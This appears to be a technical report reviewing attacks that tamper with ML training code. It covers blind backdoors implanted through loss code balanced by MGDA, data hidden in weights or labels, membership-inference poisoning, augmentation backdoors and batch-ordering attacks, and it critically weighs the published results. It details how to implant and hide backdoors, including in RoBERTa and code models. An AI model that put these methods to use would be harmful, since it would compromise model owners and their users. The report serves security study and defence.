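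Two other features of real training weaken the guarantee. MGDA finds a direction that lowers both losses on the current batch, but that direction may not lower both on the whole dataset. The owner's optimizer may also change the direction. Momentum adds part of the earlier steps to the current one, and Adam, the optimizer in the face-counting and film-review experiments, rescales the step for each weight separately.

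### MGDA and fixed coefficients on the two-digit task

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared MGDA with simpler methods on the two-digit task. They put pairs of MNIST digits side by side to make 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and trained a small convolutional network for three passes over the data. The blind loss had one term each for reading the number, adding its digits and multiplying them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

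| Method | Main task | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76 | 9.59 | 0.99 |
| Fixed coefficients, 0.33 each | 94.48 | 93.13 | 94.03 |
| Poisoned batches, 0.33 per batch | 94.17 | 92.94 | 92.16 |
| MGDA | 95.12 | 91.52 | 95.32 |
| MGDA with gradients normalised by loss | 96.04 | 95.17 | 95.47 |

(The clean model gets almost 10% on addition because the digits of a number below ten add up to the number itself.)

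MGDA with normalised gradients was best on all three tasks. It beat fixed coefficients by 1.56 percentage points on the main task, 1.44 on multiplication and 2.04 on addition. With 10,000 test images, these differences are too large to come from the choice of images, but the table does not show how much results vary between training runs. The backdoored model's lead of 0.28 points over the clean one is only 28 images and could easily be chance.

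Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that MGDA's main-task accuracy is better than that of fixed coefficients "by at least 3%", about twice the 1.56-point advantage in their table. The 3% may refer to fine-tuning an almost fully trained ImageNet model, which they discuss in the same passage and for which the table has no figures. But they also write there that MGDA helps most when the attack runs through all of training, as it did on the two-digit task, so the gain on that task should then have been larger than the gain on ImageNet.

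Fixed coefficients did rather well in this comparison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found by experiment that 0.33 worked best. A blind attacker could not run those experiments, but he would probably have guessed 0.33 anyway, since it weights the three losses equally, and that guess would have given him working backdoors on this task. Their argument that a blind attacker needs MGDA is still sound in principle, but the table has no results for badly chosen coefficients, so it does not show how much worse a wrong guess would do.

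Sener and Koltun provide better evidence that fixed coefficients can reduce accuracy. They also used pairs of MNIST digits, but overlaid them and trained a network with two output layers, one for each digit. None of the many fixed combinations they tried matched the accuracy of separate networks trained on one digit each. Equal coefficients gave 96.46% on the left digit and 94.99% on the right, compared with 97.26% and 95.90% for MGDA and 97.23% and 95.90% for the separate networks. Both of their tasks were legitimate and used the same images, so the size of MGDA's gain may not carry over to backdoors.

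Much of MGDA's success in the backdoor experiment came from normalisation. Without it, MGDA scored 91.52% on addition, worse than fixed coefficients. The attacker has to choose to normalise, and LibMTL, a library of multi-task learning methods, leaves normalisation off by default for MGDA.

MGDA tends to favour tasks with short gradients, because giving them more weight makes the combined gradient shorter. Normalising by loss divides each task's gradient by its current loss before MGDA calculates the coefficients. This shortens the gradients of tasks with a high loss, so the tasks that the model has learned least tend to get larger coefficients.

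The change has a theoretical drawback. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's algorithm applies the coefficients to the original losses, so a step is no longer guaranteed to lower all of them. In the two-weight example, suppose the main loss is 2 and the backdoor loss is 0.5. The normalised gradients are $(2, 0.5)$ and $(-2, 2)$, and MGDA gives the main task a coefficient of about 0.60, which is above the limit of 0.4, so the backdoor loss rises. The step weakens the backdoor, which the model has learned fairly well, but makes faster progress on the main task. On the two-digit task, this trade-off evidently worked better than lowering all losses at every step.

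### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation layers keep running statistics that can disrupt the attack. During training, each layer rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch, but at inference it uses its running averages instead.

The layer updates its averages whenever the model runs in training mode, including on the attacker's triggered batch. In the ImageNet experiment, every picture in that batch had the trigger and the label "hen". As the model learns to treat these pictures alike, its internal values on them drift away from those on ordinary photographs. The averages then mix the two and fit neither well, which can hurt performance on the main task.

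Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe two remedies. The attack code can replace half of the triggered inputs with ordinary ones, which makes the batch look more normal and leaves MGDA to balance the losses. Alternatively, it can freeze the running averages while the attack is active. Freezing works only if the model has already seen enough ordinary data to establish the averages, so it suits an attack late in training. It was also slower in their experiment, where the backdoor took four passes over ImageNet to reach the accuracy it otherwise reached in one.

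### Acting late in training

The attack can begin late in training, because a network that already recognises objects needs only a small change to respond to a trigger as well. In an ImageNet model already trained for 90 passes over the data, a nine-pixel pattern became a reliable trigger after about 1,000 more batches, a tenth of another pass. A single-pixel trigger, which is much harder to learn, took the full pass.

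Waiting saves computation, but the code has to determine when to start the attack from the loss alone. The threshold of 2 that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used for ImageNet would make little sense for other tasks. An untrained two-class classifier starts with a loss of about 0.69, so the attack would begin immediately. If a model's loss never fell to 2, it would never get the backdoor.

A loss that has stopped improving is a more general signal, but it can be misleading because the loss often falls again when the owner's schedule reduces the step size. Starting the attack too early wastes computation, but starting too late may leave too few steps to implant the backdoor, particularly as owners often use small steps at the end of training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov simulated a late start with a step size of 0.001, and the single-pixel backdoor still succeeded within one pass.

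If the owner fine-tunes a pretrained model, the same conditions hold from the first batch. The network already has most of what it needs for the main task, so the attack code can start the attack immediately.

### The cost in time and memory

An ordinary training step has one forward pass and one backward pass. With a main loss and a backdoor loss, the attack needs two forward passes, one on the ordinary batch and one on the triggered batch. It needs three backward passes because MGDA requires the gradient of each loss separately, and the owner's loop then backpropagates from the combined loss as usual. A third loss brings the total to three forward and four backward passes.

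Sener and Koltun avoid most of this extra computation in legitimate multi-task learning by using an approximation that needs only one backward pass for all tasks. It cut the training time of a 40-task model from 429.9 hours to 16.1. They designed it for networks in which several output layers share one body. A backdoored model has a single output layer, and the attack code computes a full gradient for each loss.

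Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that training steps on an ImageNet model took two to three times as long while the attack was active. Most of the extra time went into backpropagation. The code can reduce the slowdown to about 1.5 times by reusing coefficients calculated during the first few steps of the attack, but it then loses some of MGDA's ability to follow changes in the gradients.

The attack can add very little to total training time. In the reported measurements, it covered the last 1,000 batches of a run of 90 passes with 20,000 batches each, or about 0.05% of training. Even if those batches take three times as long, the whole run takes only about 0.1% longer. If the attack is active for one full pass, the run takes about 2% longer. An attack that is active throughout, as on the two-digit task, doubles or triples the total time.

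Memory is a harder limit, because a training job fails if it runs out of memory on even one batch. Each forward pass stores its own computational graph until backpropagation has used it. In the ImageNet experiment, with 64 images per batch and a 12-gigabyte graphics card, the attack raised peak memory use by 40%. Owners often choose the largest batch that fits in memory, and a job set up that way would crash when the attack began.

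A blind attacker cannot change the owner's batch size, but his code can compute its losses on part of each batch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov estimate that the code has to halve the batch for every extra loss. Using smaller batches throughout training can lower the model's accuracy on the main task, but they saw no significant effect when they used them only during the final pass over ImageNet.

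## What tampered training code has made models do

The blind attack takes extra time and memory, but it can produce a backdoor that works on nearly every triggered input and hardly changes the model's accuracy on its main task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested it on three image tasks and one text task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for a model trained with clean code and then for one trained with tampered code.

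| Main task | Trigger | Backdoor task | Main accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3 → 65.3 | 0 → 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 69.1 → 69.1 | 0 → 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1 → 68.9 | 0 → 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Toy figure | Answer "hen" | 69.1 → 68.7 | 0 → 99 |
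| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8 → 96.0 | 1 → 95 |
| Counting faces | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3 → 86.9 | 4 → 62 |
| Rating film reviews | The name Ed Wood | Answer "positive" | 91.4 → 91.3 | 53 → 98 |

### Backdoors that force one answer

The ImageNet experiments used ResNet18, a common image classifier with over 11 million weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov either trained it from scratch for 90 passes over the data or fine-tuned a pretrained copy for five. Fine-tuning resembles the routine updates many companies make to models already in service. The backdoored models classified triggered pictures as hens 99% of the time, while clean models almost never did.

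Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the toy, an Android figure, to test whether a blind attacker can use a real object as a trigger. The attack code had no photographs of the toy, so its synthesizer drew a crude version on the training pictures with green and yellow rectangles. The researchers then photographed the toy at a zoo, and the model responded to the real object although it had trained only on the drawing. But they do not report how many photographs they took, and the 99% may refer to pictures with drawn rectangles.

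For the film reviews, the researchers fine-tuned an 82-million-parameter version of the language model RoBERTa on 10,000 reviews and tested it on another 5,000. The clean model already rated 53% of reviews containing the trigger as positive, and the backdoor changed nearly all of the remaining 47% to positive.

This 98% is weaker evidence for a semantic trigger than it looks. Only a few of the test reviews mention Ed Wood, so the experimenters must have inserted his name into most of the triggered reviews. They also print two unedited hostile reviews that mention him in passing. The clean model rated both negative, and the backdoored model rated both positive.

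Main-task accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of the experiments. In a separate series of film-review runs, it ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% with clean code and from 90.4% to 91.2% with a lighter version of the attack, which altered half the inputs in a tenth of the batches. Because these ranges overlap, an owner who got 91% could not have told from that figure whether the code was clean.

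### Backdoors that switch the model to another task

When the trigger is present, the "hen" backdoor makes the model's output depend only on the trigger and not on the rest of the picture. The backdoored number reader and face counter still use the rest of the picture, but they perform a different task on it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat this task switching as a separate and more dangerous kind of backdoor. They imagine the number reader in a bank's automated cheque processing, where adding or multiplying the digits would change the amount paid.

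One backdoored model, which counts faces in photographs, was built from a pretrained ResNet18 and tested on 2,444 photographs. Its five outputs run from "1" to "5 or more", and the backdoor reuses them as codes for four specific people and for "none of them". When one particular pixel in a photograph is turned off, the model outputs one of these codes instead of the number of faces. An owner might install such a model to measure how full a room is, because counting seems harmless. Anyone who can alter the pixel and see the published counts could then use the model to look for the four people.

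The backdoored model identified the four people with 62% accuracy. Random guessing among the five outputs would be right 20% of the time, so the model was about three times as accurate as chance. The clean model's 4% is a poor baseline because that model was counting faces and matched the attacker's codes only by coincidence.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report how often the model names one of the four when none of them is in the photograph, and whether 62% is good enough for surveillance depends on that rate. Fewer than 2% of the training photographs showed any of the four. If 2% of the photographs in use showed one of them, and the model wrongly named one of the four in 5% of the rest, it would make about 12 correct identifications and 49 false ones in 1,000 photographs.

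The gap between 95% for arithmetic and 62% for faces makes sense. A model that can read 73 already recognizes the digits it needs to output their sum, 10, or their product, 21, so the backdoor only has to convert one answer into another. The face counter had to learn to tell people apart, which counting does not require, and it had at most a few hundred photographs of the four people to learn from.

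Changing a single pixel in a picture is enough to make the backdoored face counter perform a different task. Adversarial changes to a picture can also make an untampered model switch tasks, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that in the known example the changes cover almost 90% of the picture.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* overstates how new backdoors that switch a model to another task are, and how much they depend on tampered code. The *BadNets* network that moved every triggered digit up by one already gave answers that depended on the input, although the later paper says that earlier backdoors always produced one fixed class. The paper also says that data poisoning, unlike blind attacks, cannot produce complex behaviour. But its own number reader learned to add and multiply from poisoned batches, and a data poisoner could store the same pictures in the dataset. The attacker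 can switch a model to another task because he chooses the false labels, and tampered code lets him do this for data he has never seen.

### Storing training data in the weights

The face counter reveals something about the photographs it receives in use, but tampered code can also make a model reveal its training data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) demonstrated this three years before the blind backdoor work. In its scenario, an owner uses somebody else's code to train a model on private data, and runs it on an isolated machine that cannot send anything out. Only the finished model leaves the machine, so the code has to hide the data in the model.

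If the attacker will later be able to download the model, he can read the data from its weights. One of their methods uses the weights' signs. The code converts some of the training images into a string of values $s_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$, with one for each of the model's $n$ weights. It then adds a penalty to the loss:

$$P = \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0, -\theta_i s_i)$$

A weight $\theta_i$ adds nothing to the penalty if its sign matches $s_i$. Otherwise it adds an amount that grows with the weight's size, so training pushes it towards the sign of $s_i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strong this push is. An owner who glances at the code could mistake the term for regularisation, a legitimate penalty on large weights that many training programs include.

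Song and colleagues tried this on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people. A network trained to classify the faces by gender stored 25 of its training images so accurately that the recovered pixels were off by an average of 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The network's accuracy was 97.45%, compared with 97.44% for a clean one. On the harder task of recognising the individuals, the same penalty lowered accuracy by 2.63 percentage points, and the average pixel error rose to 7.46.

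A variant makes the weights rise and fall with pixel brightness. It needs one weight per pixel instead of eight, so it stored 200 images, but they were less sharp. Images stored in the gender classifier had an average error of 15.

### Storing training data in the answers

Often the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read the label it returns. For this case, Song and colleagues tampered with data augmentation and left the loss unchanged. Their code adds synthetic pictures to the training data, each black except for one pixel, and encodes the private images in their labels. A large network can memorise these labels even though they follow no pattern. The attacker later generates the same pictures, submits them to the model and recovers the private images from the labels it returns.

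This method needs many synthetic pictures because a gender classifier has two labels, so each picture encodes only one bit. Song and colleagues reduced the faces to 16 shades of grey, or four bits per pixel, so a face of 50 by 50 pixels needs 10,000 synthetic pictures. With 110,000 synthetic pictures, they recovered 11 recognisable faces, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 0.36 percentage points. With 170,000, about three times the size of the real training set, they recovered 17 faces, and accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points.

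Models with more classes leak data faster, because each answer carries more information. In one experiment, an attacker used only 11,000 synthetic texts to recover, without error, the first 100 words of 26 posts from a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.07 points. That result assumed the attacker knew which words occur in the training data. With a word list compiled from public sources, the attacker still recovered about nine in ten words correctly, but the loss of accuracy rose to 1.27 points.

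Seventeen faces out of some 57,000 is a small leak, although leaking even one medical image could be serious. Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, wanted to expose every training example, so they settled for much less information about each. Their code reveals only whether a given example was in the training set. Finding this out is called membership inference, and the answer can itself be sensitive. If a model was trained on cancer patients' records, knowing that someone's record was among them reveals a diagnosis.

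Membership inference normally relies on models' tendency to be more confident on examples they were trained on. This signal is weak, and strengthening it directly tends to make the model much less accurate. Chen and Pattabiraman tested an earlier data-poisoning attack that strengthens the signal by adding as many mislabelled examples as there are real ones, and it lowered accuracy by an average of 46.51 points.

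They avoided this conflict by moving the signal to a second, secret set of examples. For every training image, the tampered loss code computes a hash, a number that is in practice unique to that image. It uses the hash as the seed for a picture of random noise and also trains the model on that picture, with the same label as the original. To find out whether an image was in the training set, an attacker generates the matching noise picture and submits it to the model. If the model is very confident about the noise, it must have been trained on both the noise and the image.

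This basic version did only moderately well. At a threshold that misclassified one non-member in 1,000 as a member, it identified 52.07% of members, and it raised the model's error rate by 16.45%. Chen and Pattabiraman traced the problem to batch normalisation, which can disrupt the blind attack in the same way.

In the full version, the code also adds a second set of normalisation layers to the network. It sends an input through them if the input's pixels have a particular mean and standard deviation, which the attacker has given to all the noise pictures. On five image datasets, with 12,500 training examples each, this version found 99.99% of members at the same rate of false accusations. The best standard method found about 13% on clean models, and no more on tampered ones when it queried them with the original images. Accuracy fell by 0.77 points on average and 2.92 points in the worst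 case.

The attacker must have an exact copy of the image, because any change to it produces a different hash and so a different noise picture. The full version also depends on normalisation layers. In a network without them, the attack found 48.29% of members, compared with 9.96% for a clean model.

### Which of these are backdoors

Chen and Pattabiraman compare their tampered models to backdoored ones because both behave normally until somebody submits the right input. But some of the data-leaking methods have no trigger, so they are not backdoors by this report's definition.

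| Method | Training-code attack? | Backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty that sets the signs of weights, or ties weights to pixel brightness | Yes, through the loss | No, because there is no trigger |
| Synthetic pictures whose labels spell out data | Yes, through augmentation | Yes, in an unusual form |
| Noise pictures, basic version | Yes, through the loss | Yes, in an unusual form |
| Noise pictures with extra normalisation layers | Partly, because it also alters the network's structure | Yes, and partly an architectural one |

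The penalties on the weights add no hidden behaviour. A model that stores training images in the signs of its weights answers every input as its owner would expect, and the images leak when somebody reads the model file. Song and colleagues also describe a method that writes data into the last bits of each weight after training. It stored the most data, about 70% of the newsgroup training texts in compressed form, but it is weight tampering because it edits finished weights, even if the code that does this came with the training software.

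The synthetic pictures and the noise pictures have a trigger because the attacker can recognise and reproduce them, and ordinary inputs do not look like them. Unusually, the trigger is the whole input, so an attacker cannot add it to a photograph of a coat to make the model classify the coat as a sandal. The model has also memorised a separate answer for each picture, whereas a conventional backdoor learns one rule that applies to any input with the trigger. In the noise attack, the label is not false in any useful sense, and the attacker learns what he wants from the model's confidence.

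An owner who searches for inputs that cause wrong answers will not find data hidden in the signs of the weights, but both kinds of leak need tampered code to put the data in the model.

### Reproductions and newer models

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences with a common test procedure, includes the blind attack among its 20 implemented attacks. Wu and colleagues left out methods they found hard to reproduce, so its inclusion suggests that others can rebuild the attack without much trouble. It does not confirm the published figures. The comparison covers 12 attacks and four datasets of small images, with neither the full ImageNet nor any text. Wu and colleagues also describe the blind attack's trigger as a fixed, visible patch, so their version covers the simplest kind of backdoor in the original work but not the switch to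 another task.

Chen and Pattabiraman extended the synthetic-picture method to build their basic attack, and their models also memorised the labels of meaningless inputs. This result, obtained with different networks and data, supports the central claim of the 2017 work. They repeated their full attack on 13 network designs, with an average success rate of 99.72%.

All of these are laboratory results. Chen and Pattabiraman write that they know of no study of code poisoning that has carried out its attack in the open world, and that doing so safely would be difficult because it could harm real users.

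The models are also small by current standards. The networks in the 2017 experiments had between 300,000 and 2.6 million parameters, and the largest in Chen and Pattabiraman's had 36.5 million. The film-review model, with 82 million, is the largest and the only language model. In 2026, Hu and colleagues poisoned the training data of a model almost 50 times that size.

A brief search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of a training-code attack on a large language model in pretraining or fine-tuning. Such tests may exist, but all the recent work the search found used data poisoning. The search did not cover code for reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training favours those that score well.

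*Poison with Style* (2026) provides indirect evidence that tampered loss code could implant a backdoor in a large model. Researchers fine-tuned a code-writing model on poisoned examples so that it would write insecure code when the prompt had a certain formatting. For one common type of security flaw, the model produced vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of prompts without it. The original model's rate was 3.4%. Tampered loss code could generate the same kind of examples during fine-tuning, so there is no obvious reason why a large model would fail to learn the backdoor.

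The practical obstacles are harder to judge from small experiments. Training a large language model takes many processors working together with little memory to spare, and engineers watch the run's speed and loss closely because it is expensive. The blind attack's extra memory use might crash the run before the attack could implant a backdoor. Fine-tuning a model on a single machine is much closer to the conditions that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested.

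## Tampering with data loaders, augmentation and batch order

Tampered loss code can run the victim's model on any input the attacker wants. Data loaders and augmentation routines normally have no access to the model, so an attacker who controls them has to influence training through the batches. The attacker can change the labels, the images, or only which examples the model sees together and when.

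### Ordinary transforms as triggers

Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, put backdoors into three kinds of augmentation routine. The plainest one uses a transform that augmentation libraries offer anyway, such as rotation or blurring, as the trigger. For each picture $x$ with label $y$, the routine returns

$$(T(x),\ 0) \ \text{with probability } p, \qquad (x,\ y) \ \text{otherwise}$$

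where $T$ is the transform and 0 is the attacker's label. An honest routine would also transform some pictures at random, but it would keep their labels. The false labels teach the classifier that anything rotated, for example, belongs to class 0.

Rance and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. CutMix, one of the transforms they used, pastes a patch of one picture into another. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

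| Trigger | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, triggered | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.43 | 10.08 | 78.13 | 2.33 |
| 45° rotation | 94.66 | 100.00 | 77.45 | 100.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 94.37 | 100.00 | 77.45 | 100.00 |
| Inverted colours | 94.05 | 98.96 | 77.54 | 95.91 |
| Vertical flip | 92.46 | 98.73 | 74.97 | 91.94 |
| CutMix, patch from class 0 | 94.43 | 99.34 | 77.44 | 99.33 |

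The rotation backdoor worked on every triggered picture. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model classified 23 more of the 10,000 ordinary pictures correctly than the clean model did, a difference that could easily be chance. Vertical flips reduced accuracy the most, probably because flips are harder for a network to detect than blurring.

This simplicity limits the attacker's choice of trigger, which has to be the transform itself, as Rance and colleagues acknowledge in a 2023 workshop version of the paper. Several of these transforms also happen by accident, when someone tilts a camera or misses the focus. An owner who adds rotation to the training code probably expects the model to encounter rotated pictures in use, and testing it on a handful of them would show that it gives the same answer every time.

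*BadNets* needed false labels in the same way, but augmentation code can also implant a backdoor while leaving every label correct. *Flareon* (2022) describes a small change to augmentation code that distorts pictures with motion-based triggers without altering the labels or the loss. If the code gives each class its own distortion, the model learns to associate that distortion with the class, much as Alberti and colleagues' networks learned to associate one altered pixel with airplanes. *Flareon* also criticises the blind attack for doubling the forward and backward passes. Applying the distortion during augmentation avoids those extra passes.

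### A generator that draws the trigger

Rance and colleagues also tampered with DAGAN, a generator that takes a real picture and random noise and draws a new picture of the same class. They trained it to behave normally on every class except handwritten 1s, for which it sometimes drew a 0 with the trigger pattern. The training code gives each new picture the label of the original, so the classifier learned to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1.

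Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because no code changes a label. The term applies only loosely, because anyone who looked at the generator's output would see a picture of a 0 labelled as a 1.

The attack did much more damage to the main task than the simple transforms did. The best result on MNIST came from a generator trained to add the trigger half the time. The classifier gave the attacker's answer on 99.65% of triggered digits, but its clean accuracy was 83.30%, compared with 99.25% for a clean classifier. With a trigger proportion of 25%, the backdoor worked on only 38.60% of triggered digits and clean accuracy was 75.91%. With 75%, the backdoor worked on 85.12% and clean accuracy was 60.33%. Rance and colleagues suspect that these two generators learned to add the trigger always or never, in which case the remaining examples only disrupted their training.

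On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, clean accuracy fell from 84.14% to between 26% and 53%. The experiment used 50 of its classes with only five test pictures each, so the backdoor's success rates, from 53% to 100%, were measured on few pictures.

The backdoored classifier misreads one digit in six, an error rate no owner would accept. Rance and colleagues attribute this to the generator's task, which was to recognise the class of its input and then draw a different class from scratch, whereas an ordinary DAGAN only has to vary its input. The clean MNIST figure is the same as in the transform experiments, so it apparently comes from a classifier trained without any generator. A DAGAN without a backdoor might also have reduced accuracy somewhat, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the backdoor.

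### Steering AugMix towards a poisoned gradient

The third routine keeps the labels correct and the pictures recognisable. AugMix is a published augmentation method that applies several random chains of simple transforms to a picture, blends the results, and then blends that mixture with the original:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, T_i(x)$$

Here $T_i$ is the $i$-th chain of transforms. The weights $w_i$, which sum to 1, and the blending factor $m$ are normally random. In the tampered version, the attacker chooses them.

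This works because the optimizer uses the gradient without any record of which examples produced it. If a batch of correctly labelled pictures has nearly the same gradient as a poisoned batch, it moves the weights in nearly the same way. Searching for such a batch is called gradient matching.

The tampered routine first makes a poisoned copy of the batch in memory, with triggers and false labels, and computes its gradient. This copy never reaches the victim's model. The routine then applies AugMix to the genuine batch, computes the gradient of the result, and measures its distance from the poisoned gradient. Because $x'$ changes smoothly with $w$ and $m$, the routine can reduce this distance by adjusting them with gradient descent. After 200 adjustments, it returns the augmented images with their true labels.

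An augmentation routine does not have the victim's model, which it would need to compute these gradients exactly. The tampered code therefore trains its own surrogate model on the same batches and uses the surrogate's gradients as an estimate.

*Witches' Brew* (2020) used gradient matching for data poisoning before training-code attacks did, and compromised models trained on ImageNet. In that attack, the attacker alters images before training, whereas the AugMix attacker alters them during training and only in ways that AugMix could have produced.

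Rance and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet18 used for the blind attack, on CIFAR-10 for ten ordinary epochs, then on ten steered batches. The trigger was a flag-like pattern covering the whole image. Accuracies in the table are again percentages.

| Batch size | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.07 | 79.73 | 84.73 |
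| 64 | 83.96 | 79.53 | 89.88 |
| 128 | 83.83 | 79.10 | 95.77 |

Ten batches were enough to implant a backdoor that worked on up to 96% of triggered pictures, although the model had never trained on the trigger. Larger batches helped because they gave the search more numbers to adjust. Rance and colleagues blended 20 augmentation chains per picture, which gave 21 adjustable numbers for each picture, or 672 for a batch of 32 and 2,688 for a batch of 128.

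Clean accuracy fell by more than four points in all three cases, and the search took a noticeable amount of time. The attacker also had an advantage in this experiment because the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim's model. Someone writing an augmentation library would have to guess that architecture.

### Why the order of examples matters

An attacker can go further and alter neither pictures nor labels. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tampered only with the selection and order of the examples. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the procedure of taking small steps on random batches.)

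A model with a single weight $\theta$ and two training batches is enough to show why order matters. Let the losses on the two batches be

$$\ell_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2, \qquad \ell_2 = \tfrac{3}{2}(\theta + 1)^2$$

with gradients $\theta - 1$ and $3(\theta + 1)$. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1.

If the model trains on the first batch and then the second, the first batch has a gradient of $-1$ and moves the weight to 0.1. The second batch then has a gradient of 3.3, so the weight ends at $0.1 - 0.33 = -0.23$. If the model trains on the same batches in the opposite order, the second batch has a gradient of 3 and moves the weight to $-0.3$. The first batch then has a gradient of $-1.3$, so the weight ends at $-0.17$ instead of $-0.23$.

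Shumailov and colleagues give the general form. After one pass over $N$ batches, the weights are approximately

$$\theta - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla \ell_j(\theta) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 \ell_j(\theta)\, \nabla \ell_k(\theta)$$

where all derivatives are taken at the starting point. The first sum is the same in any order. In the example, it moves the weight to $-0.2$. The double sum measures how each step changes the gradients of the batches that come after it, and this depends on the order. It contributes $-0.03$ in one order and $+0.03$ in the other.

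The difference persists if the loader repeats the same order in every pass. The weight then settles at about $-0.62$ or $-0.46$, whereas $-0.5$ minimises the total loss. Random shuffling prevents this bias because no batch consistently comes after another.

The double sum has a factor of $\eta^2$, so a step size of 0.01 would reduce the gap between the two orders after one pass from 0.06 to 0.0006. But a real run has many more batches, and the number of pairs in the sum grows with the square of the number of batches.

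### Reordering and reshuffling only damage the model

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three things a malicious loader can do. Reordering changes the sequence of batches without changing their contents. Reshuffling moves individual examples between batches but still uses each one exactly once per pass. Replacement lets the loader repeat some examples and leave out others.

They used reordering and reshuffling to make models worse at their main task. Finding the most harmful order from the formula would take too much computation, so their code ranks examples by the surrogate's loss, on the reasoning that a large loss usually comes with a large gradient. During the first pass, it collects the examples and trains the surrogate. From the second pass on, it delivers the data in one of four orders: from low loss to high, from high to low, or in two patterns that alternate between the ends of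 the ranking.

The table gives the range of test accuracy over the four orders, in per cent. AG News is a collection of news articles.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordered batches | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Reshuffled examples | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |

These are the attacked models' best results. For reshuffling, the best result came in the first pass, before the attack started, and the image models then did little better than random guessing for almost all the remaining passes.

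Reshuffling examples across batches does more harm than reordering the batches because it makes each batch unrepresentative of the data. A random batch is a fair sample, so its gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the whole dataset. When a loader sorts the examples by loss before dividing them into batches, each batch contains only easy examples or only hard ones. Reordered batches are still fair samples, and reordering did no damage on the news articles.

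A brief attack on batch order can do lasting damage. Shumailov and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model only during its tenth pass over the training data, then returned to random order. The most damaging variant, which filled each batch with examples of a single class, undid so much of the model's progress that the damage was still measurable 90 passes later.

The damaged models have no trigger, so they are not backdoored. They fail on ordinary inputs, which an owner would discover in the first proper test. The high failure rates do not show whether a loader can implant a hidden behaviour, which Shumailov and colleagues tested separately.

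### Backdoors from genuine examples

The backdoor attack uses gradient matching again, but the loader can only choose among examples as they are. It computes the gradient of a poisoned batch $\hat{X}$, which it makes in memory and never passes on. It then looks for a batch $X_i$ of genuine, correctly labelled examples that comes closest:

$$\min_{X_i} \left\| \nabla \ell(\hat{X}) - \nabla \ell(X_i) \right\|^2$$

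Suppose the model has two weights and the poisoned batch has the gradient $(2, -1)$. Three candidate batches have the gradients $(0.5, 1)$, $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Their squared distances from the poisoned gradient are 6.25, 0.5 and 9, so the loader delivers the second batch.

Even a modest dataset contains too many possible batches to search exhaustively, so Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 at random for each step and used the best one. They selected up to 30% of each batch in the ordinary way, so that the model kept learning its main task, and used the search to choose the rest.

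This is replacement, because the loader uses some examples more often than others. The paper's title and abstract mention only the order of the data, but none of its experiments shows that a loader could implant a backdoor while using every example exactly once per pass.

The victim's model in these tests was VGG16, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The paper's results table lists a schedule of ten ordinary passes followed by ten chosen batches, but the main text describes up to 20 chosen batches in each of ten passes and then 80 more, though it says most models needed only three to five.

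The attacker either computed the model's gradients directly or, without access to it, used a ResNet-18 as a surrogate. The table shows backdoor accuracy in per cent for the flag-like trigger that Rance and colleagues later reused.

| Batch size | With access to the model | With a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 91 ± 13 | 56 ± 20 |
| 64 | 77 ± 17 | 49 ± 23 |
| 128 | 69 ± 21 | 68 ± 19 |

In the same setting, ordinary poisoning with triggered pictures and false labels made the model give the attacker's answer over 99% of the time, against about 10% for a clean model. Accuracy on clean pictures was 78% to 83% under attack and 80% to 82% with normal training, so the attack did no visible harm to the main task. The steered AugMix batches reduced this accuracy more.

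In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, losing access lowers the attack's result by 35 points, 28 points or one point when batch sizes are equal. Their headline figures of 91% with access and 68% without differ by 23 points, but they are not directly comparable because the first comes from batches of 32 and the second from batches of 128. An attacker who tampers with a library cannot choose the owner's batch size, so the surrogate attack can realistically be expected to reach about 50% to 70%.

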